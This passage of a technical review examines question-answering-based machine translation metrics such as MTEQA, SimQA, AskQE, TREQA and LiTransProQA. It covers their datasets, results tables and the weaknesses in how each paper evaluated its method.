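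Krubiński and colleagues proposed MTEQA for comparing systems, but they also measured it on single segments when they entered it in WMT's 2021 contest for metrics. *MTEQA at WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (Krubiński, Ghadery and colleagues, 2021) uses pairs of translations of the same segment that human raters scored more than 25 points apart out of 100. The result is the number of pairs where the metric and the raters ranked the two translations in the same order, minus the number where they disagreed, divided by the total. It is 1 if the metric always agrees with the raters, 0 if it agrees half the time and −1 if it never does. The paper's results table also includes BLEU for single segments and Prism, a metric that uses a paraphrasing model to compare a translation with the reference.

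| Translation direction | MTEQA, basic | MTEQA, best | BLEU | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | −0.422 | 0.017 | 0.068 | 0.143 |
| German to English | 0.041 | 0.327 | 0.413 | 0.475 |
| Chinese to English | −0.430 | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.167 |
| English to German | −0.581 | 0.159 | 0.303 | 0.447 |
| English to Czech | −0.480 | 0.227 | 0.432 | 0.619 |

The best version of MTEQA beat BLEU in four of these five directions when scoring whole systems, but lost to BLEU in all five when scoring single segments. Its score of 0.017 for Czech into English means it picked the translation people preferred 51% of the time, about as often as chance.

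Random scores would give a figure of about 0, but the basic version's figures are negative. Ties probably explain this. With only one or two questions per segment, two translations often get identical scores, and if ties count as disagreements, a metric with many ties falls well below 0. Ties would also explain why extra questions and the finer-grained chrF scores helped so much more here than they did for whole systems.

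### Which human ratings?

The 0.905 also depends on which human ratings are used. The ratings into English came from crowd workers who compared each translation with a reference. Professional translators had separately annotated eight of the Chinese–English systems and eight of the English–German ones with MQM. For Chinese into English, MTEQA's best version had a correlation of 0.818 with the crowd's ratings and 0.630 with MQM. For English into German the figures were 0.394 and 0.761. COMET correlated better with MQM than MTEQA did in both directions (0.889 and 0.965), but its correlation with the crowd's ratings for Chinese into English was only 0.188. The two sets of human ratings disagree too much for a metric to match both.

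The organisers of the 2021 contest chose MQM as the standard. *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021) reports how often each metric put two systems in the same order as the MQM annotators did. On news translations the figures were 70.5% for MTEQA, 74.1% for BLEU and 74.5% for chrF. MTEQA covered only some of the language pairs, so the comparison is rough. Still, chrF applied to the whole translation did at least as well as MTEQA, which applies chrF to a few extracted answers. MTEQA did better on the 2020 data with crowd ratings, averaging 0.905, while whole-text chrF averaged 0.879 in the results of Mathur and colleagues. It is hard to argue from these figures that asking questions added much to a plain comparison of the strings.

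The language models of 2021 are probably much of the reason. T5 could only copy out stretches of text, and the scoring methods compared letters and words without regard to meaning. MTEQA also needed a reference translation for every text, so it couldn't be used to check new translations. Krubiński and colleagues suggested writing the questions from the source text instead, which Ki and colleagues did four years later.

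### SimQA: translating the question itself

*SIMQA* (Han, Carpuat and Boyd-Graber, 2022) used questions to evaluate simultaneous translation, in which a system starts translating before the speaker has finished the sentence. To measure speed and accuracy together, it used a quiz game called Quizbowl. A quizmaster reads out a question whose clues get steadily easier, and players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. In *SIMQA*, a system translates the question word by word into English, and an English question-answering program decides when to interrupt and what to answer. The main test used 512 Polish questions from real school competitions, and a smaller one used 148 Spanish questions.

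A wrong answer scores 0. A correct answer scores the estimated probability that it would beat an average human player, which is close to 1 at the start of the question and close to 0 at the end.

Han and colleagues compared systems that wait for 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 source words before starting, then write one word for each further word they read. BLEU rose with longer waits, gaining 10 points (out of 100) between waits of 3 and 9 words before levelling off. The quiz score peaked at a wait of 9 words and then fell, because the extra accuracy no longer made up for the delay. The 9-word system also beat the systems that translated complete sentences, although the two neural ones had higher BLEU scores. The pattern across waiting times was the same with two other answering programs, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one program.

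The quiz could also show where a translation went wrong. One question describes longitude using the angle between two half-planes. The 9-word system translated the Polish for "half-plane" as "southern", and the answerer switched from "Longitude" to "Spherical coordinate". When the same system inserted a stray "a", the answer did not change, although BLEU penalises both mistakes equally. In another question, the 3-word system's translation ended after saying that Halford Mackinder "claimed that he was the first person to climb the mountain", leaving out the mountain's local name. The answerer guessed "The Geographical Pivot of History", an essay by Mackinder, instead of Mount Kenya.

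When Han and colleagues ignored speed and let the answerer read the whole translated question, an older statistical translation system did almost as well as a neural one, despite a much lower BLEU score. Both came within about 2 percentage points of a human translation. Quiz questions contain several clues to the same answer, so the answerer can still answer correctly when a translation garbles one, and it can fill gaps with background knowledge. These results all come from simulations with text and automatic players. Han and colleagues did not test whether people who don't know Polish would do equally well with the same translations.

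## AskQE: questions made from the source sentence

MTEQA needs a reference translation, and most people who have to judge a translation don't have one. Ki and colleagues consider an English speaker who can't read French but must decide whether to share a French translation of COVID-19 advice. In their example, the English sentence gives the virus's survival time as up to 24 hours on cardboard and 3 days on plastic, but the French version gives 24 minutes and 3 days. COMET scores the translation at 0.76, and the English speaker can't tell from that score that the cardboard figure is wrong. Highlighting the faulty French words wouldn't help much either, because the English speaker doesn't know what they mean.

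AskQE shows the user English questions, each with two English answers, one from the source and one from the translation. For "How long does the virus last on cardboard?" the answers are "24 hours" and "24 minutes". The user can see the discrepancy and decide whether it matters.

### From sentence to score

AskQE works on one sentence at a time. GPT-4o first breaks the English sentence into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A smaller program, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then checks each fact against the sentence and drops those that contradict it. This check is meant to remove errors before they become questions. For example, from a sentence about viruses with a "positive single-stranded RNA genome", GPT-4o extracted four facts, one of which was the false claim that the genome is double-stranded. On average, GPT-4o produced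 3.61 facts per sentence, and 3.08 remained after the check.

A language model, Llama-3 70B in the final version, reads the source sentence and its surviving facts and writes about 3.4 questions on average. The same model answers each question twice, once from the source sentence and once from a backtranslation of the candidate translation into English. As with QAGS, a badly worded question may therefore get the same answer from both texts.

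The translation's score is the average similarity between the two answers to each question. Ki and colleagues tried measuring similarity with exact match, word-overlap F1, BLEU, chrF and SentenceBERT, a model that represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers so that the two lists can be compared. In the cardboard example, F1 gives "24 minutes" a score of 0.5 because it shares "24" with the correct answer. The plastic question scores 1, so the translation scores 0.75.

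Writing questions from facts worked better than writing them from the sentence alone, at least with Llama-3 70B, the model that Ki and colleagues chose. Without facts, it wrote more questions (5.03 per sentence), but fewer of them had clear answers in the source sentence. On English–Spanish translations with planted errors, the average F1 gap between minor and critical errors was about 0.09 without facts and 0.14 with them. For the smaller Gemma-2 9B, the facts hardly mattered, with a gap of about 0.06 without them and 0.07 with them.

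The filter contributed less than the facts did. Ki and colleagues report that removing it narrows the gap between minor and critical errors, but in their English–Spanish results the gap narrows only for exact match, from about 0.14 to 0.12. With F1, it is 0.14 with or without the filter. Filtering 971 sentences takes just over a minute.

The rest of the system is slower. For the same 971 sentences, fact extraction took 20 minutes and cost just under a dollar, and the questions and answers took another 76 minutes on eight graphics processors. MetricX took two minutes on one. Ki and colleagues therefore suggest running a cheap metric first and using AskQE only on translations that score below some threshold. That saves money, but AskQE would never check any fluent mistranslation that the cheap metric scores above the threshold.

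### Reading the translation through a second translation

Ki and colleagues use Google Translate for the backtranslation. They justify backtranslating by arguing that a model answers more accurately from English text and that translating back rarely hides an error.

Ki and colleagues compared the backtranslation design with cross-lingual answering, in which the model answers the questions once from the English source and once from the foreign text, and SentenceBERT compares the two sets of answers. Averaged over five languages, the backtranslation design scored 0.903 for translations with a misspelling and 0.767 for translations with an altered meaning. The cross-lingual design scored 0.218 and 0.189. The gap between the harmless error and the serious one is much wider with backtranslation, which they take as support for that design.

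The comparison probably reflects how the answers were scored more than how well the model answered. Translations with nothing worse than a typo scored only 0.218, which can't mean that the model misread most of them. More likely, SentenceBERT gave low marks to correct answers because it was comparing an answer in English with one in, say, Hindi. The two designs' scores fell by similar proportions, 15% and 13%. A fairer test would have told the model to read the foreign text and answer in English, which today's much stronger multilingual models would probably do well.

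The comparison also can't show whether backtranslation hides errors, so Ki and colleagues checked this separately on translations with planted critical errors. They gave GPT-4 the reference translation, the altered translation and its English backtranslation, and asked whether the error was still identifiable in the backtranslation. GPT-4 judged that it was in 90% of cases for altered meanings, 88% for harmful additions and 87% for omissions. The lowest rate was 83%, for omissions in Tagalog.

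So backtranslation hid roughly one critical error in eight. GPT-4 may have misjudged some of these cases, but "rarely" understates the rate. If a backtranslation restores the correct meaning, both sets of answers come from correct English, and no question can reveal the error. An English speaker would see matching answers and share the faulty translation.

Backtranslation may be more likely to hide errors in real use than in this test. GPT-4o planted the errors and Google Translate did the backtranslation, so there was no particular reason for the two to make the same mistakes. Someone who uses the same service in both directions has less protection, because a service that wrongly pairs an English word with a French one may make the same pairing in reverse and return the original word.

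Backtranslation adds errors too, as Ki and colleagues expected. One English sentence describes an early drug trial in "small numbers of people". When its Chinese translation was altered only by swapping in a synonym, the answerer gave the number of people as "Unknown". A Spanish translation misspells "pecho" (chest) as "puedo" (I can), so the answer about where the pain is became "In the center of my can". A Spanish patient could probably guess the intended word, but the English reader would reasonably reject the translation.

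### Planted errors in COVID-19 texts

To develop AskQE, Ki and colleagues built a dataset called ContraTICO. They took 971 English sentences about COVID-19 from sources such as Wikipedia, research articles and medical conversations. The sentences already had reference translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. GPT-4o made eight altered versions of each reference translation, each with one kind of error. Five kinds counted as minor and three as critical.

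The table gives the scores of the final version of AskQE, averaged over the five languages. The examples come from the Spanish and French texts and are shown in English, except for the misspelling.

| Planted error | Example | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling (minor) | "médecins" → "médins" | 0.815 | 0.682 |
| Word order (minor) | "avoid crowded places" → "crowded places should be avoided" | 0.805 | 0.669 |
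| Synonym (minor) | "clinical staff" → "medical staff" | 0.801 | 0.663 |
| Changed intensity (minor) | "fever" → "high fever" | 0.795 | 0.654 |
| Harmless addition (minor) | "examination" → "medical examination" | 0.788 | 0.646 |
| Harmful addition (critical) | "fever" → "fever and muscle pain" | 0.785 | 0.639 |
| Omission (critical) | "a vaccine or antiviral treatment" → "an antiviral treatment" | 0.708 | 0.577 |
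| Altered meaning (critical) | "relieve the pain" → "relieve the pleasure" | 0.496 | 0.384 |

AskQE is good at catching altered meanings. One English sentence reports that 2,692 of 7,162 patients (37.6%) had an underlying condition and 4,470 (62.4%) had none. The altered Spanish translation swaps the two groups by moving a negation. It keeps every number, so a metric that compares words would barely penalize it. AskQE's questions ask how many patients had a condition and how many had none, so four of its five answers changed and the translation would score 0.2.

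Omissions are harder to catch because they usually affect only some of the questions. One source sentence gives the genome size of coronaviruses as 26.4 to 31.7 kilobases, and the altered Spanish translation omits the lower figure. The answerer replied "31.7 kilobases" when asked for the range, for the lower limit and for the upper limit. Only the last answer is right, but the other two share words with the correct answers, so the average F1 score is still about 0.72.

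AskQE barely distinguishes harmful additions from harmless ones. Harmful additions score 0.785 on average and harmless ones 0.788, and in French and Hindi the harmful ones score slightly higher. Ki and colleagues say that their system detects additions that change the meaning, but these averages don't support that. As with questions written from a reference, none of AskQE's questions covers material that only the translation contains, so an addition is detectable only when it appears in the answer to another question. For instance, a translation about transit cards required a "real name and address" instead of only a real name, and the extra words appeared in the answer about what was mandatory.

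Ki and colleagues acknowledge trouble with changed intensity and harmless additions. If "high blood pressure" becomes "very high blood pressure" in the translation, the F1 score is 0.86. They want a high score here because they count these errors as minor, but they label whole categories rather than individual cases. One of the two examples of a harmless addition that they gave GPT-4o changes "patient" to "adult patient" in an instruction to keep certain patients away from the surgery, so the instruction no longer covers children. In an example of changed intensity, difficulty breathing becomes severe difficulty breathing in a list of symptoms, and a reader with milder trouble might conclude that the list doesn't apply. Some of the similarity between minor and critical scores may therefore come from the labels.

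The AskQE paper also reports no score for the unaltered translations. A translation with one misspelling falls 0.185 short of a perfect score, and some of that gap must come from the backtranslation and the answerer, but we can't tell how much without the missing score. If the unaltered translations score about 0.82, AskQE barely detects six of the eight kinds of error, and only omissions and altered meanings lower the score clearly. If they score 0.95, AskQE detects all eight but gives most of them similar scores.

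The high correlations between AskQE and other metrics on ContraTICO are less impressive than they look. Ki and colleagues report 0.871 with xCOMET and 0.923 with MetricX (ignoring the sign, since a lower MetricX score is better). Correlations this high almost certainly come from comparing average scores for the eight kinds of error, not scores for single sentences. With only eight points, the very low average for altered meanings largely determines the correlation. ContraTICO also can't serve as an independent test, because Ki and colleagues used it to choose the final version from 15 combinations of model and question-writing method, partly because that version correlated well with those metrics and separated minor from critical errors.

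### Real errors in biomedical texts

BioMQM, the second dataset, contains errors that translation systems actually made. For *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) had linguists with medical experience use MQM to annotate 21 systems' translations of biomedical abstracts. Ki and colleagues used 5,216 of these translations, from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. They sorted the translations by the most severe error in each, from "neutral" (a remark that carries no penalty) to "critical".

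The average F1 score was 0.736 for translations whose worst error was neutral, 0.720 for minor, 0.700 for major and 0.688 for critical. Scores fall as severity rises, but only by 0.048 in total, compared with a difference of 0.319 between misspellings and altered meanings in ContraTICO. With SentenceBERT the range is only 0.011. The table has no row for translations without errors, so the comparison is only among faulty ones. The translation that turned 24 hours into 24 minutes scored 0.75, which is higher than the average for translations with only neutral errors.

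The overall averages probably understate what AskQE can do, because the mix of languages changes from one severity to the next. Most of the major errors are in German, where scores run high. Of the 510 neutral remarks, 216 are in Russian, where they run low. Within each language the gap between neutral and serious errors is usually wider:

| Translation from English into | Neutral | Minor | Major or critical |
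|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Spanish | 0.785 | 0.735 | 0.728 |
| French | 0.843 | 0.721 | 0.695 |
| Russian | 0.694 | 0.703 | 0.648 |
| Chinese | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.618 |

The French figures are based on very little data, since the dataset has only 14 neutral remarks in French. The table also shows why a single pass mark for all languages would be unfair. Spanish translations with a serious error score 0.728 on average, while Chinese translations with only a neutral remark score 0.705. Backtranslation from Chinese may produce English that is further from the original wording, which lowers the F1 score even when the meaning survives.

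Ki and colleagues also measured how well AskQE ranks individual translations, using Kendall's correlation. This is the share of translation pairs that the metric and the human scores order the same way, minus the share they order differently. AskQE with SentenceBERT reached 0.265, the highest of the metrics they compared. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 63% of pairs the same way as the annotators, compared with 50% for guessing.

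That is low, but other metrics also do poorly on these texts. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET reached 0.287 on biomedical translations and 0.328 after further training on 6,000 biomedical judgements. The comparison with AskQE is rough because they used three different language pairs and COMET also used a reference translation.

Many of the errors in BioMQM are ones that questions about content shouldn't be expected to find. Of the 6,737 errors in the part that Ki and colleagues used, 1,575 are misspellings and 1,447 are passages that don't read fluently. Only 1,569 concern accuracy, which covers mistranslated, untranslated and added text. The human scores penalise all of these, so even a perfect test of adequacy would often disagree with them. A better correlation with the scores also wouldn't prove that AskQE had become better at finding wrong doses.

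### Accept or reject

Ki and colleagues then simulated, without human participants, their English speaker's decision to accept or reject a translation. For each BioMQM translation, the correct decision was to accept it if the annotators had found nothing worse than a minor error, and otherwise to reject it. The researchers used each metric to make these decisions and measured its accuracy as the share that were correct.

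A metric that gives a score needs a threshold, and they set it without looking at the human annotations. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the scores as a blend of two bell curves, one for good translations and one for bad. It estimates the centre, width and size of each curve. For a translation with score s, the probability that it belongs to the bad group is

P(bad | s) = w₁N₁(s) / (w₁N₁(s) + w₂N₂(s))

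Here N₁ and N₂ are the heights at s of the low-scoring and high-scoring curves, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of translations that belong to each. The method rejects translations that are more likely to come from the low curve. It always finds two groups, whether or not the scores form two. The number of rejections depends on the shape of the score distribution, not on how many translations are unsafe.

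They also tried a simpler rule for AskQE, which rejects a translation if the number of mismatched answers exceeds 1, 3 or 5.

| Basis for the decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AskQE, F1 | 75.75% |
| AskQE, more than 5 mismatches | 74.19% |
| BT-Score (similarity of source and backtranslation) | 68.85% |
| AskQE, more than 3 mismatches | 68.37% |
| AskQE, SentenceBERT | 63.77% |
| xCOMET, score | 63.77% |
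| xCOMET, predicted errors | 61.00% |
| MetricX | 59.57% |
| AskQE, more than 1 mismatch | 42.16% |

AskQE with F1 scores highest, and the other metrics range from 59.6% to 68.9%. The table has no baseline that ignores the translation. Ki and colleagues list 510 neutral, 3,960 minor, 2,126 major and 141 critical errors. If each error were a separate translation, accepting everything would be right for the 4,470 neutral and minor cases out of 6,737, or 66.3%. On that assumption, MetricX, both versions of xCOMET and AskQE with SentenceBERT all do worse than accepting every translation.

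The comparison is imperfect, because the simulation counts translations and one translation can contain several errors. But other figures suggest that accepting everything would score even higher than 66.3%. A rule that rejects a translation only if more than five answers mismatch scores 74.19%. This rule accepts nearly everything, because AskQE generates about 3.4 questions per sentence and very few sentences can have that many mismatches. Accuracy also rises steadily as the rule gets more lenient.

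The other is a count of the cases where the F1 rule disagreed with the annotators. It disagreed on 2,102 of the 2,126 major errors and 138 of the 141 critical ones, but only on 751 of the 3,960 minor ones. Unless the count is mislabelled, the rule accepted almost every translation with a serious error. It could then be right 75.75% of the time only if about three-quarters of the translations deserved acceptance, and accepting all of them would do about as well or better. The headline result would therefore not be evidence that AskQE helps anyone reject a dangerous translation.

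The result may also be hard to reproduce. The GitHub user erythm, in *AskQE-BinaryQA*, lists about 50% accuracy and a Kendall correlation of 0.171 for the original AskQE on BioMQM. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a personal project that gives no details of how erythm ran the original system.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this decision because it treats the two mistakes as equal. An English speaker who rejects a good translation loses some time or pays a translator, but accepting one that gives 24 minutes instead of 24 hours could make somebody ill. More useful measures would have been the share of seriously faulty translations that each metric catches and, ideally, the share of good ones it rejects.

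The simulation also reverses the ranking of AskQE's own markers. SentenceBERT had the best correlation with the human scores but only 63.77% accuracy, 12 points behind F1. Unlike correlation, which depends on the order of the translations, accuracy depends on where the threshold falls. SentenceBERT's averages for the four severities are so close that a small shift in the threshold could change many decisions. F1 may have been more accurate because its threshold happened to accept more translations.

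None of this tests what AskQE does best, which is showing readers conflicting answers such as "24 hours" and "24 minutes" side by side so they can judge the difference. *ASKQE* left open how best to present the answers, and *Should I Share this Translation* (2025) later showed people the full table of questions and answers instead of a score.

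## TREQA and LiTransProQA on literary translation

AskQE checks one sentence at a time, which suits health advice better than fiction. In a story, the meaning of a sentence often depends on the sentences around it. Here is an invented Spanish passage: "Ana esperaba a su hermano. Llegó tarde y no dijo nada." The first sentence means "Ana was waiting for her brother." The second leaves out its subject, as is normal in Spanish, so by itself it could mean that either he or she arrived late and said nothing. "She arrived late and said nothing" is a correct translation of the second sentence alone, but it is wrong in the story, where the brother arrived late.

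A program that compares the second sentence only with its own translation can't detect this mistake. Translation systems can now process whole documents, but most widely used metrics still work sentence by sentence, as *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* points out. Learned metrics were also trained mostly on ratings of single sentences. WMT's organisers collected those ratings over many years, and Fernandes and colleagues think collecting as many for whole documents would be impractical.

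*Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) splits a long translation into segments, matches each with its part of the source, scores each pair with an existing metric and averages the scores. This lets a metric such as COMET score a whole book, but it still scores each segment separately, so "She arrived late" could pass even if the error is clear from the rest of the book.

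A question can test meaning that depends on more than one sentence. If asked "Who arrived late?", a reader of the Spanish will answer "Ana's brother", while a reader of the translation will answer "Ana".

### How TREQA tests a paragraph

In TREQA, a language model first takes the role of a teacher and writes reading questions in English, with an answer to each, from the source text, the reference translation or both. It is told to choose answers that are key phrases, concepts or names and that could expose a mistranslation. The model may also see the candidate translations, which makes the questions candidate-aware.

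TREQA discards the question writer's own answers, which serve only to keep the questions answerable. The answerer, also a language model, reads each candidate translation and copies out a short passage that answers the question, which leaves it less room to invent something plausible. The same answerer then produces a new correct answer from the reference, or from the source if there is no reference. Fernandes and colleagues added this step because a question writer that had seen the candidates often copied its answers from the first one in the list, so a mistake there could become the "correct" answer.

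TREQA scores answers with LERC, a model trained on crowd workers' judgements of how well a given answer matches a correct one. LERC takes the passage, the question and both answers as input and outputs a score from 1 to 5. Unlike exact match and F1, it should be able to treat "10 mg" and "10 milligrams" as equivalent. Fernandes and colleagues also tried scoring with a general-purpose language model, but it gave 4 to so many answers that candidate translations often tied. LERC works well in English, which is one reason they tested TREQA only on translations into English.

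### Five items ahead of COMET

Fernandes and colleagues judged TREQA by its contrastive accuracy, the share of translation pairs in which a metric gives the higher score to the translation that an expert preferred. Random guessing would score about 50%.

The first dataset, LITERARY, comes from *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023). In that study, translators compared a language model's translation of a whole paragraph with three alternatives. Two came from the same model translating sentence by sentence, with and without the paragraph as context, and the third came from Google Translate. For each pair, the translators marked the errors in both versions and chose the better one. Fernandes and colleagues used the 180 of the 540 items that were translated into English, from Polish, Japanese, French, German, Russian and Chinese.

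They compared TREQA with MTEQA, with several metrics that don't use questions, and with GEMBA-MQM, which asks a language model to find and grade errors as an MQM annotator would. The table shows contrastive accuracy in percent. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to whether the question writer saw the candidate translations.

| Metric | With a reference | From the source only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 52.2 | |
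| MTEQA | 43.3 | |
| COMET | 62.2 | 46.1 |
| xCOMET | 61.7 | 55.6 |
| GEMBA-MQM, GPT-4o | | 40.6 |
| GEMBA-MQM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 51.1 |
| GEMBA-MQM, Qwen2.5 72B | | 55.0 |
| TREQA, GPT-4o, unseen | 59.4 | 43.9 |
| TREQA, GPT-4o, seen | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| TREQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unseen | 63.3 | 56.1 |
| TREQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seen | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| TREQA, Qwen2.5 72B, unseen | 64.4 | 57.8 |
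| TREQA, Qwen2.5 72B, seen | 64.4 | 46.7 |

TREQA's best result, 65.0%, is 117 correct out of 180 items. COMET got 112 right and xCOMET 111. TREQA's five-item lead over COMET could well be due to chance, since accuracy measured on 180 items can easily be 7 points away from the true accuracy. The items may also not be independent, because each paragraph in the original study produced three comparisons.

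The 65.0% is also the highest score among the six TREQA variants that used a reference. They average 62.5%, almost the same as COMET's score. Nobody could have known in advance that GPT-4o with candidate-aware questions would score highest, especially as the same setting lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. Fernandes and colleagues write that TREQA beats all other metrics on LITERARY when the question writer sees the candidates, "especially" with Sonnet and Qwen, but in their table Sonnet falls from 63.3% to 58.3% and Qwen does not change.

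Matching COMET is still a respectable result, since COMET learned from a large collection of human ratings and TREQA used none. TREQA's users can also read the questions and answers to find out why one translation lost. MTEQA did worse than guessing, probably because of ties again.

Without a reference, the six TREQA variants average 52.7%, barely better than guessing and below xCOMET's 55.6%. Part of the reason seems to be that the answerer copies a phrase from the English candidate but has to compose an English answer from the foreign source. Fernandes and colleagues tested Qwen on reading questions written by people. Its average F1 was 0.77 when it copied answers from English passages and 0.46 when it composed answers about the same passages. When it composed answers about German, Russian and Chinese passages, F1 was between 0.32 and 0.36.

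Most of that drop comes from the change of instructions, and the foreign language adds a smaller loss. Qwen's composed answers were about seven to nine times as long as the correct ones, compared with three times for copied answers, so a source-only TREQA often compares a terse phrase with a wordy explanation. The learned marker penalized these differences less than F1 did. Its average score was 4.76 for copied answers, 4.41 for composed answers about English passages and about 4 for composed answers about foreign passages. But a marker that tolerates such differences in form is less able to distinguish a good translation from a slightly worse one. Clearer instructions might fix much of this.

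### Human translators against Google Translate

The second dataset, PAR3HUMAN, is harder. Its pairs come from *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), in which professional literary translators chose between a published human translation and Google Translate's version of the same paragraph. They preferred the human translation about 84% of the time, mainly because Google Translate's version was too literal or its sentences didn't connect well. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) reports that readers still have this preference.

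The human translation is one of the two candidates, so no metric could use it as a reference. The TREQA rows in this table are for candidate-aware questions.

| Metric | German | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, source-only version | 37.3 | 33.3 | 51.3 |
| xCOMET, source-only version | 53.3 | 41.3 | 54.7 |
| GEMBA-MQM, GPT-4o | 44.0 | 33.3 | 52.0 |
| GEMBA-MQM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.0 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
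| GEMBA-MQM, Qwen2.5 72B | 55.3 | 44.0 | 55.3 |
| TREQA, GPT-4o | 46.7 | 43.3 | 56.0 |
| TREQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0 | 47.3 | 58.0 |
| TREQA, Qwen2.5 72B | 45.4 | 46.7 | 58.7 |

Several metrics fell below 50%. The percentages fit 150 pairs per language, so COMET agreed with the experts on 50 of the 150 French pairs, far too few to be chance. COMET must have preferred Google's version in most of the pairs. A literal translation stays close to the wording of the source, and a metric trained on news sentences may well count that closeness as quality. An evaluator who always picked the human translation would have scored more than 20 points higher on average than any row in the table.

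Sonnet did better when it marked errors directly, averaging 59.1% over the three languages, than when it wrote and answered questions in TREQA (52.4%). GPT-4o did better with TREQA (48.7%) than with marking errors (43.1%), and Qwen did about equally well with both. Questions may help a model that judges long passages badly, but they seem to worsen the results of a model that judges them well. A human translator's advantage in fiction lies partly in rhythm, register and choice of words. A model reading the two versions can take that advantage into account, but TREQA can detect it only if it changes the answer to some question.

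### When the question writer sees the translations

Most questions about a paragraph of fiction get the same answer from both candidate translations, so a question writer should do better when it can see where the translations differ.

On PAR3HUMAN, all three models did better in all three languages when the question writer could see the candidates, and the average rose from 47.0% to 50.5%. On LITERARY the average barely changed, either with references (62.4% unseen, 62.6% seen) or without (52.6% and 52.8%), though individual models' results changed by up to 13 points in either direction. One possible reason is that a human translation and a Google translation differ in obvious ways, while many of the LITERARY pairs come from the same language model and differ more subtly. When Fernandes and colleagues ran each Qwen model five times with some randomness in its output, seeing the candidates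 lowered the average accuracy of the smallest model and raised that of the two larger ones. It also made the largest model's results on LITERARY vary less from run to run.

The drawback is that a translation's score now depends on its competitors. Suppose a publisher compares translations A and B, and A wins. If the publisher then adds translation C, the question writer sees a different set and writes different questions, so A's score changes and A might lose to B. A score from one comparison therefore can't serve as a pass mark or show whether a system has improved since last year. To measure improvement, the developer has to score the old and new translations together. Errors shared by all the candidates may also get less attention, because comparing the candidates doesn't reveal them.

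Fernandes and colleagues tried a version in which the question writer sees one candidate at a time and TREQA pools the questions. They conclude that showing all the candidates together works better on average, but their figures for both methods average 52.1% across both datasets and two sizes of answerer. Separate questions could be reused when a new candidate is added, which would make scores depend less on the set of candidates, although with pooling, C's questions still count in A's score.

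In the same comparison, replacing the 72-billion-parameter answerer with a 7-billion-parameter one made almost no difference to overall accuracy, so anyone building such a test can use a small model to answer the questions. Choosing what to ask is harder than answering, because even a small model can easily find a phrase in a paragraph.

### Do the answers contain the errors?

The LITERARY translators had marked the faulty words in each translation, so Fernandes and colleagues could measure how well the answers to TREQA's questions covered these errors. Exact coverage is the share of marked errors that appear in full in at least one answer. Partial coverage is the average chrF similarity between each marked error and the answer most similar to it.

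If an expert marked "She arrived late" as an error, the answer "She arrived late and said nothing" contains the whole error. The answer "arrived" contains only part of it, and a reader couldn't tell from that answer what was wrong.

Exact coverage tended to rise and fall with contrastive accuracy across the models and settings. Candidate-aware questions always raised partial coverage but did not always improve rankings. For Qwen without a reference, they lowered exact coverage, and accuracy dropped from 57.8% to 46.7%. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the answers have to contain the whole error, and that paraphrases or fragments of it aren't enough.

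That is reasonable evidence that the questions find real errors, but coverage can overstate how many they find. A long answer is more likely to contain a marked error by accident, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. An answer can also contain an error without lowering the translation's mark, if the marker accepts it. A closer test would measure how many of the marked errors led to a low mark.

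GPT-4o also sorted the questions by type. Most were about concepts or the consequences of an action or event, and candidate-aware questions called for personal judgement less often than the others. This mix suits a test of information, but it means that TREQA has almost no questions about style, which is a large part of literary translators' work. When TREQA failed, the cause could be the question writer, the answerer or the expert's unclear preference.

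### LiTransProQA asks about the translation itself

*LITRANSPROQA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first published in May 2025) addresses style directly. The team worked with professional literary translators and researchers to write 25 questions on topics such as literary devices, tone, cultural references and the author's voice. A language model reads the source and the candidate translation and answers each question with yes, no or maybe. The answers add up to a score, and no reference translation is needed.

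LiTransProQA is a different kind of test from TREQA, despite its name. A TREQA question might be who arrived late, which a model has to answer from the translation alone. If the translation is wrong on this point, the answer will be wrong too, whatever the model's opinion of the translation. A LiTransProQA question might be whether the translation keeps the author's tone, and the model sees both the source and the translation. Its answer can't be marked, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. A "yes" is the model's opinion, just as an adequacy score is an annotator's. Splitting that opinion into 25 questions makes it easier to inspect and probably more consistent.

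Zhang and colleagues tried questions on whether the core meaning came across and whether anything was missing, but dropped them because the model nearly always answered yes. This was sensible for their purposes, since a question that always gets the same answer can't rank translations. But those questions came closest to asking whether the information survived. A translation of the medicine label that gives the tenfold overdose could do very well on the final list, because it keeps the tone of the original and has no metaphors or cultural references to lose.

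Zhang and colleagues report that LiTransProQA's correlation with human judgements was up to 0.07 higher than that of the best existing metrics. It also ranked professional human translations above machine ones more often than the other metrics did, by more than 15 percentage points. Weighting the questions by how important professional translators thought them improved its results a little further. The comparison included TREQA's source-only version and xCOMET, which gained only marginally from further training on literary texts. LiTransProQA also worked with openly available models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, so a publisher could run it without sending an unpublished manuscript to an outside company.

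Zhang and colleagues report that LiTransProQA performs about as well as trained student evaluators. That may be a low bar, at least where the students used MQM. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, which produced one of the sets of ratings used to test LiTransProQA, found that students using MQM failed to rate nearly 60% of human translations above machine ones. More experienced evaluators and simpler rating schemes did better.

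### A test by professional translators

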